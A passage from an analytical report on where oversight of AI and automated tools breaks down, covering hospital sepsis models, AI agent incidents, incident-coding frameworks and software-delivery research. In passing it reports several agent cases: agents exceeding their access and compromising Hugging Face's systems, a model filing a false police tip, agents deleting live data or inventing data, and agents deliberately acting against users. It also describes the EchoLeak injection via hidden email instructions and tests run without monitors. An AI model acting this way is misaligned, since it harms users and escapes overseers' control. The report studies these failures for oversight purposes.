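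Most alerts were false, and the results varied widely between hospitals. The score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had far more false alarms using Michigan's. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis already met the criteria for sepsis by then.

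### Duke sent the alerts to different nurses

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automated warnings, which caused alarm fatigue and did not improve patients' outcomes. Duke's clinicians proposed a new sepsis project in 2015, and they and the data scientists who joined them designed the staff's work at the same time as the model. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the result, Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

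Emergency staff were tired of alerts, so the team sent the sepsis alerts to rapid-response nurses instead, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. During each 12-hour shift, one of these nurses followed the emergency patients on a tablet, read the records of those at high risk and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. Patients went on the treatment list only after that physician had reviewed the case and agreed. The nurse then checked that tests and antibiotics followed on time.

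Before the launch, Sepsis Watch ran silently on live data for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. They had agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk. Duke had matched the number of alerts to what the nurse could handle, whereas the wholesaler quadrupled its output without giving its reviewer more hours.

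A governance committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders received weekly reports on the number of alerts, how long patients waited for a nurse to assess them, and whether treatment was on time. Changes needed the committee's approval. In one early change, the rapid-response nurses began calling the bedside nurse directly instead of phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on.

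Sepsis Watch provided scores without explanations, which Duke's clinical leaders accepted in exchange for better predictions. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) argues that a hospital can hold such a system accountable by other means. Those means took a lot of work at Duke, where the project used about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the time of students and other trainees.

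### The work behind a phone call

A chart of Duke's process shows the call from nurse to physician as a single arrow. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a study of Sepsis Watch for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins found that making this call took a lot of effort that was often hidden and undervalued. They call this effort "repair work" because nurses had to mend working relationships that the tool had disrupted.

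The nurses were phoning senior physicians they had often never met to raise a diagnosis that physicians normally make themselves. One nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Head nurses held pizza parties to build support among their colleagues. Nurses learned the physicians' schedules and asked how they were doing to judge their mood, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*.

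Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Nurses avoided calling around shift changes, discussed several patients in one call, and mentioned details from a patient's record to show that they had read it. Hao writes that the nurses settled on one call a day, but the eight in this study did not describe such a limit, and it is hard to reconcile with a treatment that has to start within hours.

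Some nurses waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they phoned, although the model's predictions were already good in the first hour. The weekly reports could show that patients were waiting, but not that a nurse was nervous about calling. One nurse said that if a physician was not worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them." This is what one would expect from the heart surgery study. Duke made the call part of the nurse's job, so raising a concern took less courage, but pressing it was still difficult.

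The physicians were less enthusiastic than the nurses. They complained of interruptions, and one said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This resembles the flaw that Michigan found in Epic's model. Duke's developers had included tests and treatments in the model's data because these improved its predictions. Careful organization had not prevented the problem, but it helped Duke find it within months, because the physicians had someone to complain to. Duke then stopped requiring calls about patients whose physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

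Missed cases were harder to learn from because they did not lead to a call. One physician knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call. The interviews may make the program look better than it was, since the participants were volunteers and four of the 15 had helped design it.

A case in Nevada suggests why Duke's rule that a physician must agree before treatment matters. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, told Scientific American about a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with low blood pressure. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug instead. The hospital would not comment on the case, so this is one person's account. If it is accurate, the protocol required staff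 to act on the prediction as if it were an order, and the patient's safety depended on a nurse refusing and a physician happening to overhear.

### Fewer deaths in San Diego

Hao reports that Sepsis Watch "dramatically reduced" deaths from sepsis, but attributes the claim to anecdotes from Duke's managers and clinicians. Sendak and colleagues had no outcome data in 2020. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), none had appeared by early 2024.

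Boussina and colleagues did measure deaths for their own model, COMPOSER, which they introduced in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. They studied 6,217 patients with sepsis over the 705 days before launch and the 145 days after. The alerts appeared in the electronic health record, where the nurse had to choose a response. Nurses each received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and more than half the time they chose to notify a doctor immediately.

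Before the launch, 10.3 percent of the patients died in the hospital, and afterwards 9.5 percent did. The researchers estimated a larger benefit, 1.9 percentage points or 22 lives, because their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4 percent without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on that predicted rise. The prediction may be right, since it took account of how ill the patients were, the season and longer trends. But every emergency department in the system had started using COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months to check it against.

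Five months is also a short time, and staff may have paid more attention to sepsis while the tool was new. The researchers did not study patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

Boussina and colleagues think the nurses' calls help explain the improvement. Patients received antibiotics almost seven hours sooner when the nurse said they would notify a doctor than when the nurse suspected no infection. However, nurses presumably called about the patients who seemed most likely to be infected, whom doctors would have treated sooner anyway. Patients also got antibiotics almost as early when the nurse reported that sepsis tests or treatment were already under way as when the nurse said they would notify a doctor.

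### Was it the model or the organization?

We can't conclude from the evidence that Duke and San Diego did better because they chose the right people to receive the alerts. The hospitals also differed in their models and patients, and the researchers measured different things.

| | Epic's first version at Michigan | Sepsis Watch at Duke | COMPOSER at San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Outside supplier | Duke staff | UC San Diego researchers |
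| Patients | Hospital inpatients | Emergency patients | Emergency patients |
| Who handled alerts | Not part of the evaluation | Rapid-response nurses | Emergency nurses |
| Main evidence | Accuracy of scores | Interviews, observation and the developers' own account | Deaths and treatment before and after |

Duke's nurses might have achieved little with Epic's first model, because most of their calls to physicians would have been about false alarms. Duke's model might also have worked well without the nurses. There is also no good evidence that patients at Michigan did worse than patients at Duke.

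Some studies come closer to separating the effect of the model from the effect of the organization. Wong and colleagues report that four health systems switched to the new version of Epic's sepsis model without changing their other procedures. The share of alerts that were correct roughly doubled with the same staff, so a better model improves accuracy by itself. The researchers did not measure whether patients benefited.

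A weak model may also be useful if the right people use it. Boussina and colleagues cite a small randomized trial of Epic's score at one hospital, in which patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as physicians. But the trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it can't show that including pharmacists made the difference.

In San Diego, two hospitals in the same system introduced the same model and alert. Deaths fell significantly at the one that serves many disadvantaged patients, but not at the more specialized one. Local organization, the mix of patients, or chance could explain the difference. A more convincing experiment would randomly assign hospitals to send one model's alerts either to rapid-response nurses or to emergency physicians.

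### Which hospitals check their models

Michigan, Duke and San Diego are academic centers with researchers who can test a model. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports on a broader study of US hospitals, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, in which Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some groups of patients. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

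Hospitals tested their predictive models more if they developed their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Yet 79 percent of the hospitals that used models got some from their electronic health records supplier, MedTech Dive reports. A hospital has more need to test a model when it doesn't know how the model was built, but hospitals that build their own already employ people who can do the testing.

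Hospitals can acquire these tools more easily than the ability to check them. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), having the market-leading records system was associated with more than one additional use of predictive AI, out of seven in the survey. A high operating margin made no clear difference. Together with the findings of Nong and colleagues, this suggests that a hospital's records-system supplier strongly affects how much predictive AI it uses, while its finances have more to do with whether anyone tests those tools.

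More recent figures look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier, and that most of those hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Small, rural and independent hospitals were slower to adopt the tools. Some of the apparent progress in testing may depend on how researchers count evaluations. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) counts a type of evaluation only if it covered most or all of a hospital's predictive models, and a looser definition would give a higher figure.

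These surveys also can't show whether the tests were sound. If a hospital tested Epic's first model using billing codes and included scores from after treatment had begun, it could truthfully report that it had checked the model's accuracy on its own patients, and it might well have been satisfied with the result, as Epic was.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, according to company figures that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan team published its results.

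## At which level oversight broke down

Testing Epic's first sepsis model locally before use could have revealed its weakness years earlier. Such a test is a process-level check, as are the checks missing in most of the other cases.

The table lists each failure under the level that controlled the last check capable of preventing most of the harm. The delay is the time from the first signal until someone recognized the failure. Many entries are inferences, because the organizations have published little about how they discovered the failures.

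| Case | Origin | First signal | Surfacing point | Delay | Level | Remedy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr and Replit | Agent could change a database used for both testing and live data | Agent overwrote code and invented data | The customer, Lemkin | Days | Process | Separate test and live data |
| PocketOS | Agent could delete live data and backups | Systems went down | The customer, Crane | Minutes | Process | 48 hours to undo a deletion |
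| AWS Cost Explorer | Agent had broad permissions and needed no second approval | Not public | Probably AWS staff | Not public | Process | Peer review for access to live systems |
| Amazon retail | Advice from an old wiki, and a change outside the approval process | Not public | Probably shoppers | Apparently minutes | Process | Two reviews per change on critical systems |
| Meta | Agent posted wrong advice and an employee acted on it | Not public | Apparently Meta staff | Not public | Process | Not public |
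| OpenAI | Agents under test could reach the internet | A team saw the agents' message board | Hugging Face | About seven weeks | Process | Duty to escalate, and to pause after severe alerts |
| Anthropic's false tip | Model could submit forms on live websites | Spam label at the police department | Anthropic | Probably over two months | Process | No live web access in internal evaluations |
| Air Canada | Chatbot and web page gave different rules | Refund claim | The passenger | Under three months | Process | Note to update the chatbot |
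| Commonwealth Bank | Job cuts based on calls the bot took | Overtime, and team leaders on the phones | Call center staff | Probably weeks | Governance | Cuts reversed |
| Deloitte Australia | AI tool completed citations that nobody verified | Errors the team caught before delivery | An academic | About seven weeks | Process | Corrected report and partial refund |
| Robodebt | Averages used as proof of debt | Legal advice | Compliance staff | Over a year | Governance | Averaging stopped, almost four years later |
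| Epic's sepsis model | Supplier tested it with a different definition of sepsis | False alarms and missed patients | Researchers at one customer | Up to three years | Process | New version of the model |

Ten of the twelve failures are at the process level and none are at the team level, in large part because of the rule used to classify them. Classifying failures by who could have required the missing check would put almost all of them at the governance level. Amazon's executives, for example, could have insisted on a second approval before December 2025. Classifying them by who made the last mistake would move several to the team level, where Amazon and Meta placed theirs.

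The last column mostly lists what organizations announced. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract responses from 9,705 entries in three AI incident databases, with one news article per entry. They recorded what the press reported and did not check whether anyone carried out the responses or whether they worked. Between 37 and 42 percent of their labels fell into categories missing from an existing list of risk controls, including legal action, financial measures and "Avoidance & Denial".

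### Permissions, warnings and measures

At SaaStr, PocketOS and both of Amazon's businesses, a person or a program could change a live system without another person's approval. Anthropic's model could also submit a form to the police without approval. The harm ranged from one message in a spam folder to 6.3 million lost orders, so a missing check is a poor predictor of how bad the result will be.

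The two AI companies had also run their tests without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Claude was running without Anthropic's standard misuse detection and monitoring when it entered other organizations' systems. There is a practical reason to omit these safeguards, because a monitor that looks for hacking would constantly interrupt a hacking test, but these tests also gave the models the most reason to attack something.

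Some warnings reached parts of an organization where nobody was required to respond. Air Canada's representative could note the chatbot's mistake but not settle the claim, and a law firm's advice on Robodebt stayed in draft. OpenAI's new protocol may solve this problem because it specifies which teams must respond. It would have helped less with Robodebt, where senior officials heard the objections and had the authority to act on them.

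Commonwealth Bank counted calls the bot had taken, the Robodebt officials counted letters that led to a debt, and Epic counted alerts that came after treatment had begun. These figures looked good, but each could rise without anyone being better off. They either left out callers on hold, people with false debts and patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, or counted them as successes.

### Where the cases disagree

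Whether adding a reviewer helps depends on what the reviewer knows. It might have helped at Amazon, where a second AWS engineer would have seen a plan to delete a running system. Extra review can also be useless. Deloitte's report went through a review that missed invented books, and the Robodebt plan passed through two departments, a Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman, who saw mostly what the departments chose to provide.

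The cases also support different conclusions about centralization. OpenAI is centralizing its incident response after separate teams received related warnings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Epic moved the other way with its second model, which learns from each hospital's own patients. A central team can more easily connect scattered warnings, but local staff are more likely to know whether an output is wrong.

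Fear of speaking up explains less than the heart surgery study would suggest. Early signals existed in nearly every case where the record is good enough to tell, but Lemkin had nobody above him to fear, and the bank's staff and Colleen Taylor did speak up.

### Sixty-two agent incidents

Twelve well-known cases are a small and uneven sample. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) codes 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents from 2023 to July 2026. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database and most of the rest from companies' postmortems and researchers' disclosures. The paper sorts causes into four layers and assigns each incident one primary layer, plus any others that contributed.

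| Layer | Primary cause | Involved at all |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the individual agent | 84% | 85% |
| Interaction among agents | 11% | 27% |
| Human supervision | 3% | 69% |
| Engineering operations (deployment, monitoring, rollback) | 2% | 79% |

The two columns give very different impressions because Telukunta and colleagues assigned the primary cause to the earliest layer that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly. Tight limits on what an agent may do can stop almost any failure, including one that a supervisor also missed, so most primary causes fall in the first layer. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They had predicted that a substantial share of primary causes would fall in the second and third layers, and they reported that the prediction failed.

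The level at which oversight failed in OpenAI's incident depends on the rule used to assign it. Under the earliest-layer rule, the failure was in control of the individual agent, because an agent confined to approved connections would not have reached the internet. Under a rule based on the last chance to prevent the harm, it was in human supervision, because staff resumed the evaluations four days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems. Someone interested in what was new about the incident might choose interaction among agents, because the agents had shared a message board. One could also argue for engineering operations, because monitors were missing. A company would hire different people depending on which answer it accepted.

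The layers do not closely match the team, process and governance levels. No layer covers the goals that executives set, so the scheme has no obvious place for a cause like Robodebt's savings target. The sample also differs from the twelve cases in the earlier table, none of which involved an attacker. Attacks, such as hidden instructions that make an agent leak data, were among the most frequent descriptions in the first layer.

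### When AI models do the coding

Telukunta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the features of each candidate from its source text twice, with the instructions worded differently each time. A program then applied the rules to assign the layers. The two passes agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That agreement is high, but it mainly shows that the wording of the instructions made little difference. A model that misreads a news story will probably misread it the same way the second time, like the AI reviewer that shares the author's blind spots. Telukunta and colleagues also make this point, and when they repeated the exercise with a model from OpenAI, agreement dropped to 0.64.

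Most of the disagreements were about whether a candidate was an agent failure at all. The first author settled all of them, and the sample grew from 50 incidents to 62. Having a second company's model read the candidates therefore added nearly a fifth of the final sample.

The contributing causes are much less reliable. The average overlap between the two models' lists was 0.17, measured as the number of layers on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, if one model lists supervision and operations and the other lists only operations, the overlap is 0.5.

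The 69 and 79 percent figures depend almost entirely on those lists. Human supervision was involved in 43 incidents but was the primary cause of only two, and engineering operations was involved in 49 but was the primary cause of only one. The 84 percent figure is therefore fairly reproducible but partly a product of the rule, while the models disagreed most on the figures that are more informative about organizations. If accident investigators independently coded even 20 of the incidents, their results would show which model, if either, is accurate.

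### Two outages not linked to AI

Even if the 79 percent figure were perfectly reliable, it would need a comparison with systems without AI, where bad changes and missing monitors also cause failures. Two large failures of this kind occurred in the same week of November 2026.

Microsoft traced a worldwide failure of its email and office services partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The defect did no harm until a later network change exposed it, which makes it a typical latent condition. Microsoft said AI and agents were not the cause.

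On November 13, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after communications became unstable at 17 of its 22 en route control centers. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of router. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fiber had made the conflict worse. The FAA's backup communications used the same network, so they were not an independent safeguard, just as a second reviewer who misses the same faults as the first is not an independent check.

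The FAA had expanded SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, to the whole country three days before the outage. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* reports that officials did not link the two. If investigators had taken longer to find the router problem, the timing alone would have cast suspicion on SMART. The router explanation is still provisional. According to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that nobody had made a final determination.

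Someone classifying both outages by Telukunta and colleagues' definitions would probably find a failure of engineering operations in each. The 79 percent they report could therefore be an ordinary rate for software failures, with or without agents. Amazon's March 5 outage resembles these two more than it resembles the PocketOS deletion.

It can also be difficult to rule AI out as a cause. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency that month to patching software flaws that AI had helped find. Whether that counts as an AI failure depends on how far back an investigator traces the causes. Outages may not even be more common than before. *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026), by a security journalist, blames decades of underinvestment and asks whether people are simply paying more attention.

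### Boundaries in Iyer's model

Several of the twelve failures involved a hand-off between organizations or departments, where coverage is worst in Iyer's theoretical model of engineering teams. Iyer scored each kind of team from 0 to 2 on each of its abilities to detect, contain and escalate a given failure. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as poor coverage. Neither ordinary software teams nor mixed teams had any poorly covered failures, but teams built around agents had five out of 15.

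In one of the worst cases, a supplier updates its model, and the outputs stay the same on average but vary more. The customer's software receives data in the same format as before, so no alarm goes off (0 for detection). The supplier can restore the old model once somebody works out what happened (1 for containment). Neither side is responsible for handling the problem (0 for escalation). The total score rises from 1 to 3 if the customer's system checks for unusual variation.

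Iyer tested the result by naming an owner for the boundaries, the rules that tools must follow and chains of actions, which removed all five poorly covered failures. So the finding comes close to restating the model's assumption that those owners are missing. Iyer also reasonably left out failures that a team could not have, such as an unauthorized action by an agent at a company without agents. But when Iyer instead scored every failure for every team, ordinary software teams came out worst.

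A panel of three engineering managers found nearly all of the scenarios plausible. Two said they would like the systems that receive an agent's output to allow for variation, but did not expect to get such systems. This suggests the problem is familiar but doesn't show how often it does harm. A survey could test the assumption directly by asking companies who is responsible for the boundary between an agent and the system that uses its output, and comparing their incident records.

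Iyer ran into the same classification problem as Telukunta and colleagues. The Air Canada case fits both autonomy, because the chatbot stated a rule that did not exist, and ownership, because the parties disputed who was liable. Iyer chose ownership, but that choice depends on an argument the airline made to a tribunal long after the chatbot answered, so a different legal defense could have put the same failure in another category.

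### Does structure determine where a failure surfaces?

The delays in the table vary more with the kind of failure than with the kind of organization, so "determines" in this report's title is too strong for these cases. The failures at tiny PocketOS and enormous Amazon were both obvious within minutes, because a missing database or a broken checkout stops people from working or shopping. Invented footnotes, averaged incomes and unreliable risk scores look normal, so they lasted for weeks or years in a consultancy, a government and hospitals.

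Structure seems to matter more for who recognizes a quiet failure. Moffatt had a screenshot, the academic knew the literature, Michigan's researchers had patient outcomes, and Hugging Face had its own system records. Each had information that did not come from the tool and a reason to look at it. An organization can decide whether any of its own people have both.

Publicity also makes internal oversight look weaker than it is. At the wholesaler with every check in place, staff and monitors caught 90 of 100 faults and customers found the other ten. Suppose the public hears about half of the faults that customers find and 1 percent of the rest. It would then learn of about five faults found by customers and one found internally, and would conclude that the company rarely catches its own mistakes.

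There is some evidence that this happens with AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for a May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted a staff member who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong post, argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents attacked another company. Other AI companies may have had similar failures that outsiders don't know about because the agents have not yet reached outside systems.

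Much of the evidence about these organizations comes from the organizations themselves. OpenAI's account is the main source for what its staff knew in May and June, Amazon chose which cause to name and called it "user error", and L3Harris explained a fault in a network it runs. Assuming that undisclosed controls don't exist is no more reliable than trusting these accounts. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 companies' agent deployments from public documents, counting any undocumented control as absent, and all 35 landed in the lowest band. They call the scores lower bounds. A company with excellent controls that it never describes would score the same as one with none.

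Finally, whoever chose each origin in the table already knew the outcome. Replit's shared database looks like an obvious mistake now, but many apps presumably ran on the same arrangement for months without losing data.

### What an investigator would need

Aviation investigators use a scheme that traces an accident from one person's unsafe act up through supervision to the organization's practices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this "human factors" approach to AI agents without assuming that they think like people. It distinguishes system factors, such as training data and standing instructions, from contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools. Both can lead to cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a plan incorrectly.

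At PocketOS, the agent's broad access would be a contextual factor, and its misjudgment about the storage volume would be a cognitive error. Any weakness in how Cursor's software limited the agent would be a system factor. The categories are useful because a different company could fix each kind of problem.

Public information rarely gives an investigator enough detail to tell where oversight broke down. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories do not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two faults would need different repairs.

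To tell them apart, investigators need logs of everything the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions. They also need a history of changes to the system and details of each tool, including how the agent got access and what state the tool was in before and after. Ezell and colleagues want companies to put redacted logs in incident reports and keep the full versions for investigators. But logs may be deleted before investigators need them. They note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer if it detected a violation of its rules. The problems with Deloitte's footnotes surfaced about seven weeks after delivery, when a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

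Logs can also be incomplete or altered. Axios reported that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for part of the company's security monitoring tool. No public evidence shows that they changed any records, but an investigator would have to check.

The scheme covers the agent in more detail than the people around it. It has no separate place for an alert that nobody forwarded or a manager who approved a restart. To trace those, an investigator needs messages, approvals and interviews, the kind of material the Royal Commission used to reconstruct Robodebt.

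METR published a proposal for independent investigations on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts. The proposal focuses mainly on why the model misbehaved and how training contributed. Of the access requested, staff interviews would reveal the most about why people let the tests continue.

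Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine OpenAI's conduct. They propose a federal body that could investigate without permission and compel documents and testimony. Senator Blumenthal's office sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, but one senator has to rely on the company to answer fully.

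Legal powers would make investigators less dependent on companies' own accounts, but a body that investigated only serious incidents would still see mostly the failures that got past companies' internal checks. Aviation also has systems for reporting near misses. Anyone running a similar system for AI would have to persuade companies to report the faults they caught in time.

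## Organizational practices and the evidence for them

Near-miss reporting can make a company that reports the faults it catches look more dangerous than one that notices nothing. Amy Edmondson ran into this problem several years before the heart surgery study, when she compared drug errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

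Edmondson then brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed the staff without knowing the results or the hypotheses. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. In a more punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more.

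The study shows that a count of reported errors is a poor way to judge which units were safer. It does not prove that the open units were safer, because nobody knew the true number of errors in the eight units.

### What it takes to predict safe use

Suppose one unit makes 20 drug errors in a month and detects 80 percent of them, so it reports 16. Another makes 40 and detects 25 percent, so it reports 10. The second unit looks safer because it reports fewer errors, but it misses 30, compared with four in the first.

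Even the true totals can mislead, because the units may do different amounts of work. If the first unit gave 1,000 doses and the second gave 4,000, the first made errors twice as often per dose. The reported figure combines three things:

Reported errors = doses given × errors per dose × share detected

A manager who punishes mistakes could lower the last number, see fewer reports and believe that safety had improved. For an AI tool, the equivalent of doses might be the number of code changes released, customers answered or hours an agent spends with access to live systems.

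A researcher also has to record a practice before failures happen to show that it predicts safe use of AI. Someone who surveyed Amazon's retail business in April 2026 would have found two reviews per change on critical systems and major outages the month before, and might have linked the reviews to the outages even though the outages came first. Success can also come before a practice, as with the profitable hospitals that could afford to test their prediction models.

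Detection is the hardest part to measure. Researchers can plant known errors, as Litvak did in psychology papers, or inspect a random sample of each team's work with equal effort. They can also count outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths.

### Small changes, automated tests and rollback

The largest body of evidence on everyday software practices comes from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025.

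DORA measures software delivery by *throughput* and *instability*. Throughput is how quickly and how often changes reach users, including how fast a team recovers from a failed release. Instability is the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned and happen because of an incident. Both instability measures are rates per release, so they account for differences in how often teams release.

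In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent higher instability. In 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) also pointed out. When throughput and the failure rate both rise, the number of failures grows faster than either. If a team goes from 100 releases a month with 5 percent failing to 150 with 6 percent failing, its failures rise from five to nine.

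DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where people used more AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing an argument some people make, that instability is tolerable if AI also helps teams fix things faster.

These results come from people describing their own work at a single point in time. DORA says it compares people with different levels of AI adoption, which is weaker than showing that AI caused the difference. Its measure of adoption also combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. Instability might therefore be associated more with trusting AI too much than with using it. The survey mostly describes chatbots and code suggestions, because 61 percent of respondents never used AI in "agent mode", where it works in the background with little supervision.

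DORA then tested 15 practices that might make AI more useful and found good evidence for seven. One of them is working in small batches, which means short tasks, few lines of code per change and few changes per release. On teams that worked this way, AI adoption was associated with greater improvements in product performance and less friction at work. Individuals on these teams gained slightly less from AI, which DORA attributes to AI's ability to produce a lot of code at once.

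The benefits DORA found for the seven practices do not include lower instability. DORA suspects that AI increases instability partly because large batches are harder to review, which is plausible. But if that were the main reason, AI use should be associated with less instability in teams that keep their changes small, and DORA reports no such result.

Teams that rolled back changes more often benefited more from AI in their overall performance, but DORA says that relying on rollback does not directly reduce instability. Frequent rollback, like a high count of drug errors, is ambiguous. A team may roll back often because it releases many bad changes, or because it notices bad changes that other teams leave in place.

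Rollback can still limit the harm after something goes wrong, a benefit that DORA's measure of instability would largely not capture. But returning code to an earlier version does not restore a deleted database, so a team that is very good at rolling back code can be unable to recover lost data. The recovery of PocketOS's data depended on a copy that the deletion had not reached.

Some evidence on automated tests comes from computer records, which avoid the problems of self-report. CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests software each time a developer changes it. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), describes data from more than 22 million of these runs in August 2026. The success rate of tests on the main version of customers' code had risen from a five-year low, developers were repairing failures sooner,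 and teams were running more checks per change.

This is encouraging, but a successful test run only shows that the software passed the tests its owners had written. Nobody at the wholesaler had written a check against the contract file. CircleCI also found that activity on unfinished work had risen by 40 percent since the first quarter, while most teams were not delivering faster. Part of the improvement could come from teams holding risky changes back for longer. CircleCI sells testing, so it also has an interest in the conclusion.

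Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity because its developers had more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). To learn whether the review helped, one would need Spotify's failure rates before and after it.

In *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the returns on AI, DORA predicts that the instability will pass and gains will follow, in a J-curve like the one in manufacturing. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster.

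That is a forecast, and the guide's financial figures are also rough. InfoQ (2026) reports a calculated return of 39 percent, which DORA calls a "high-uncertainty estimate". The next large survey could test the forecast. If experienced users of AI still have more failed releases than similar teams that use it less, it would be wrong to call the problem "temporary".

### Who should approve a change

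A 2019 DORA survey found that approval by boards outside the team slowed delivery and was not associated with fewer failures. This is a reason to be cautious about two-person review, which seems the obvious remedy for the failures at Amazon.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a team makes ten changes each workday and a board meets once a week for two hours. The board has 2.4 minutes for each of the week's 50 changes, less than the breast radiologists had for each patient. Its members did not write the code and may never have used the system. If the wait for approval leads the team to release all 50 changes at once and something breaks, any of them could be the cause.

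Having a colleague review each change individually, on the day it is written, avoids most of these problems. The 2019 finding therefore counts against sending every change to a committee, a common reaction to an AI failure, but not against two-person review or approval in general.

The finding may understate the value of approval boards. Companies with dangerous systems or a history of failures may be more likely to set up boards, which would make boards look useless even if they prevented some failures. The finding also dates from 2019, when people wrote nearly all the code. An outside approver might be more valuable when an agent writes the code and has no information about which database is live.

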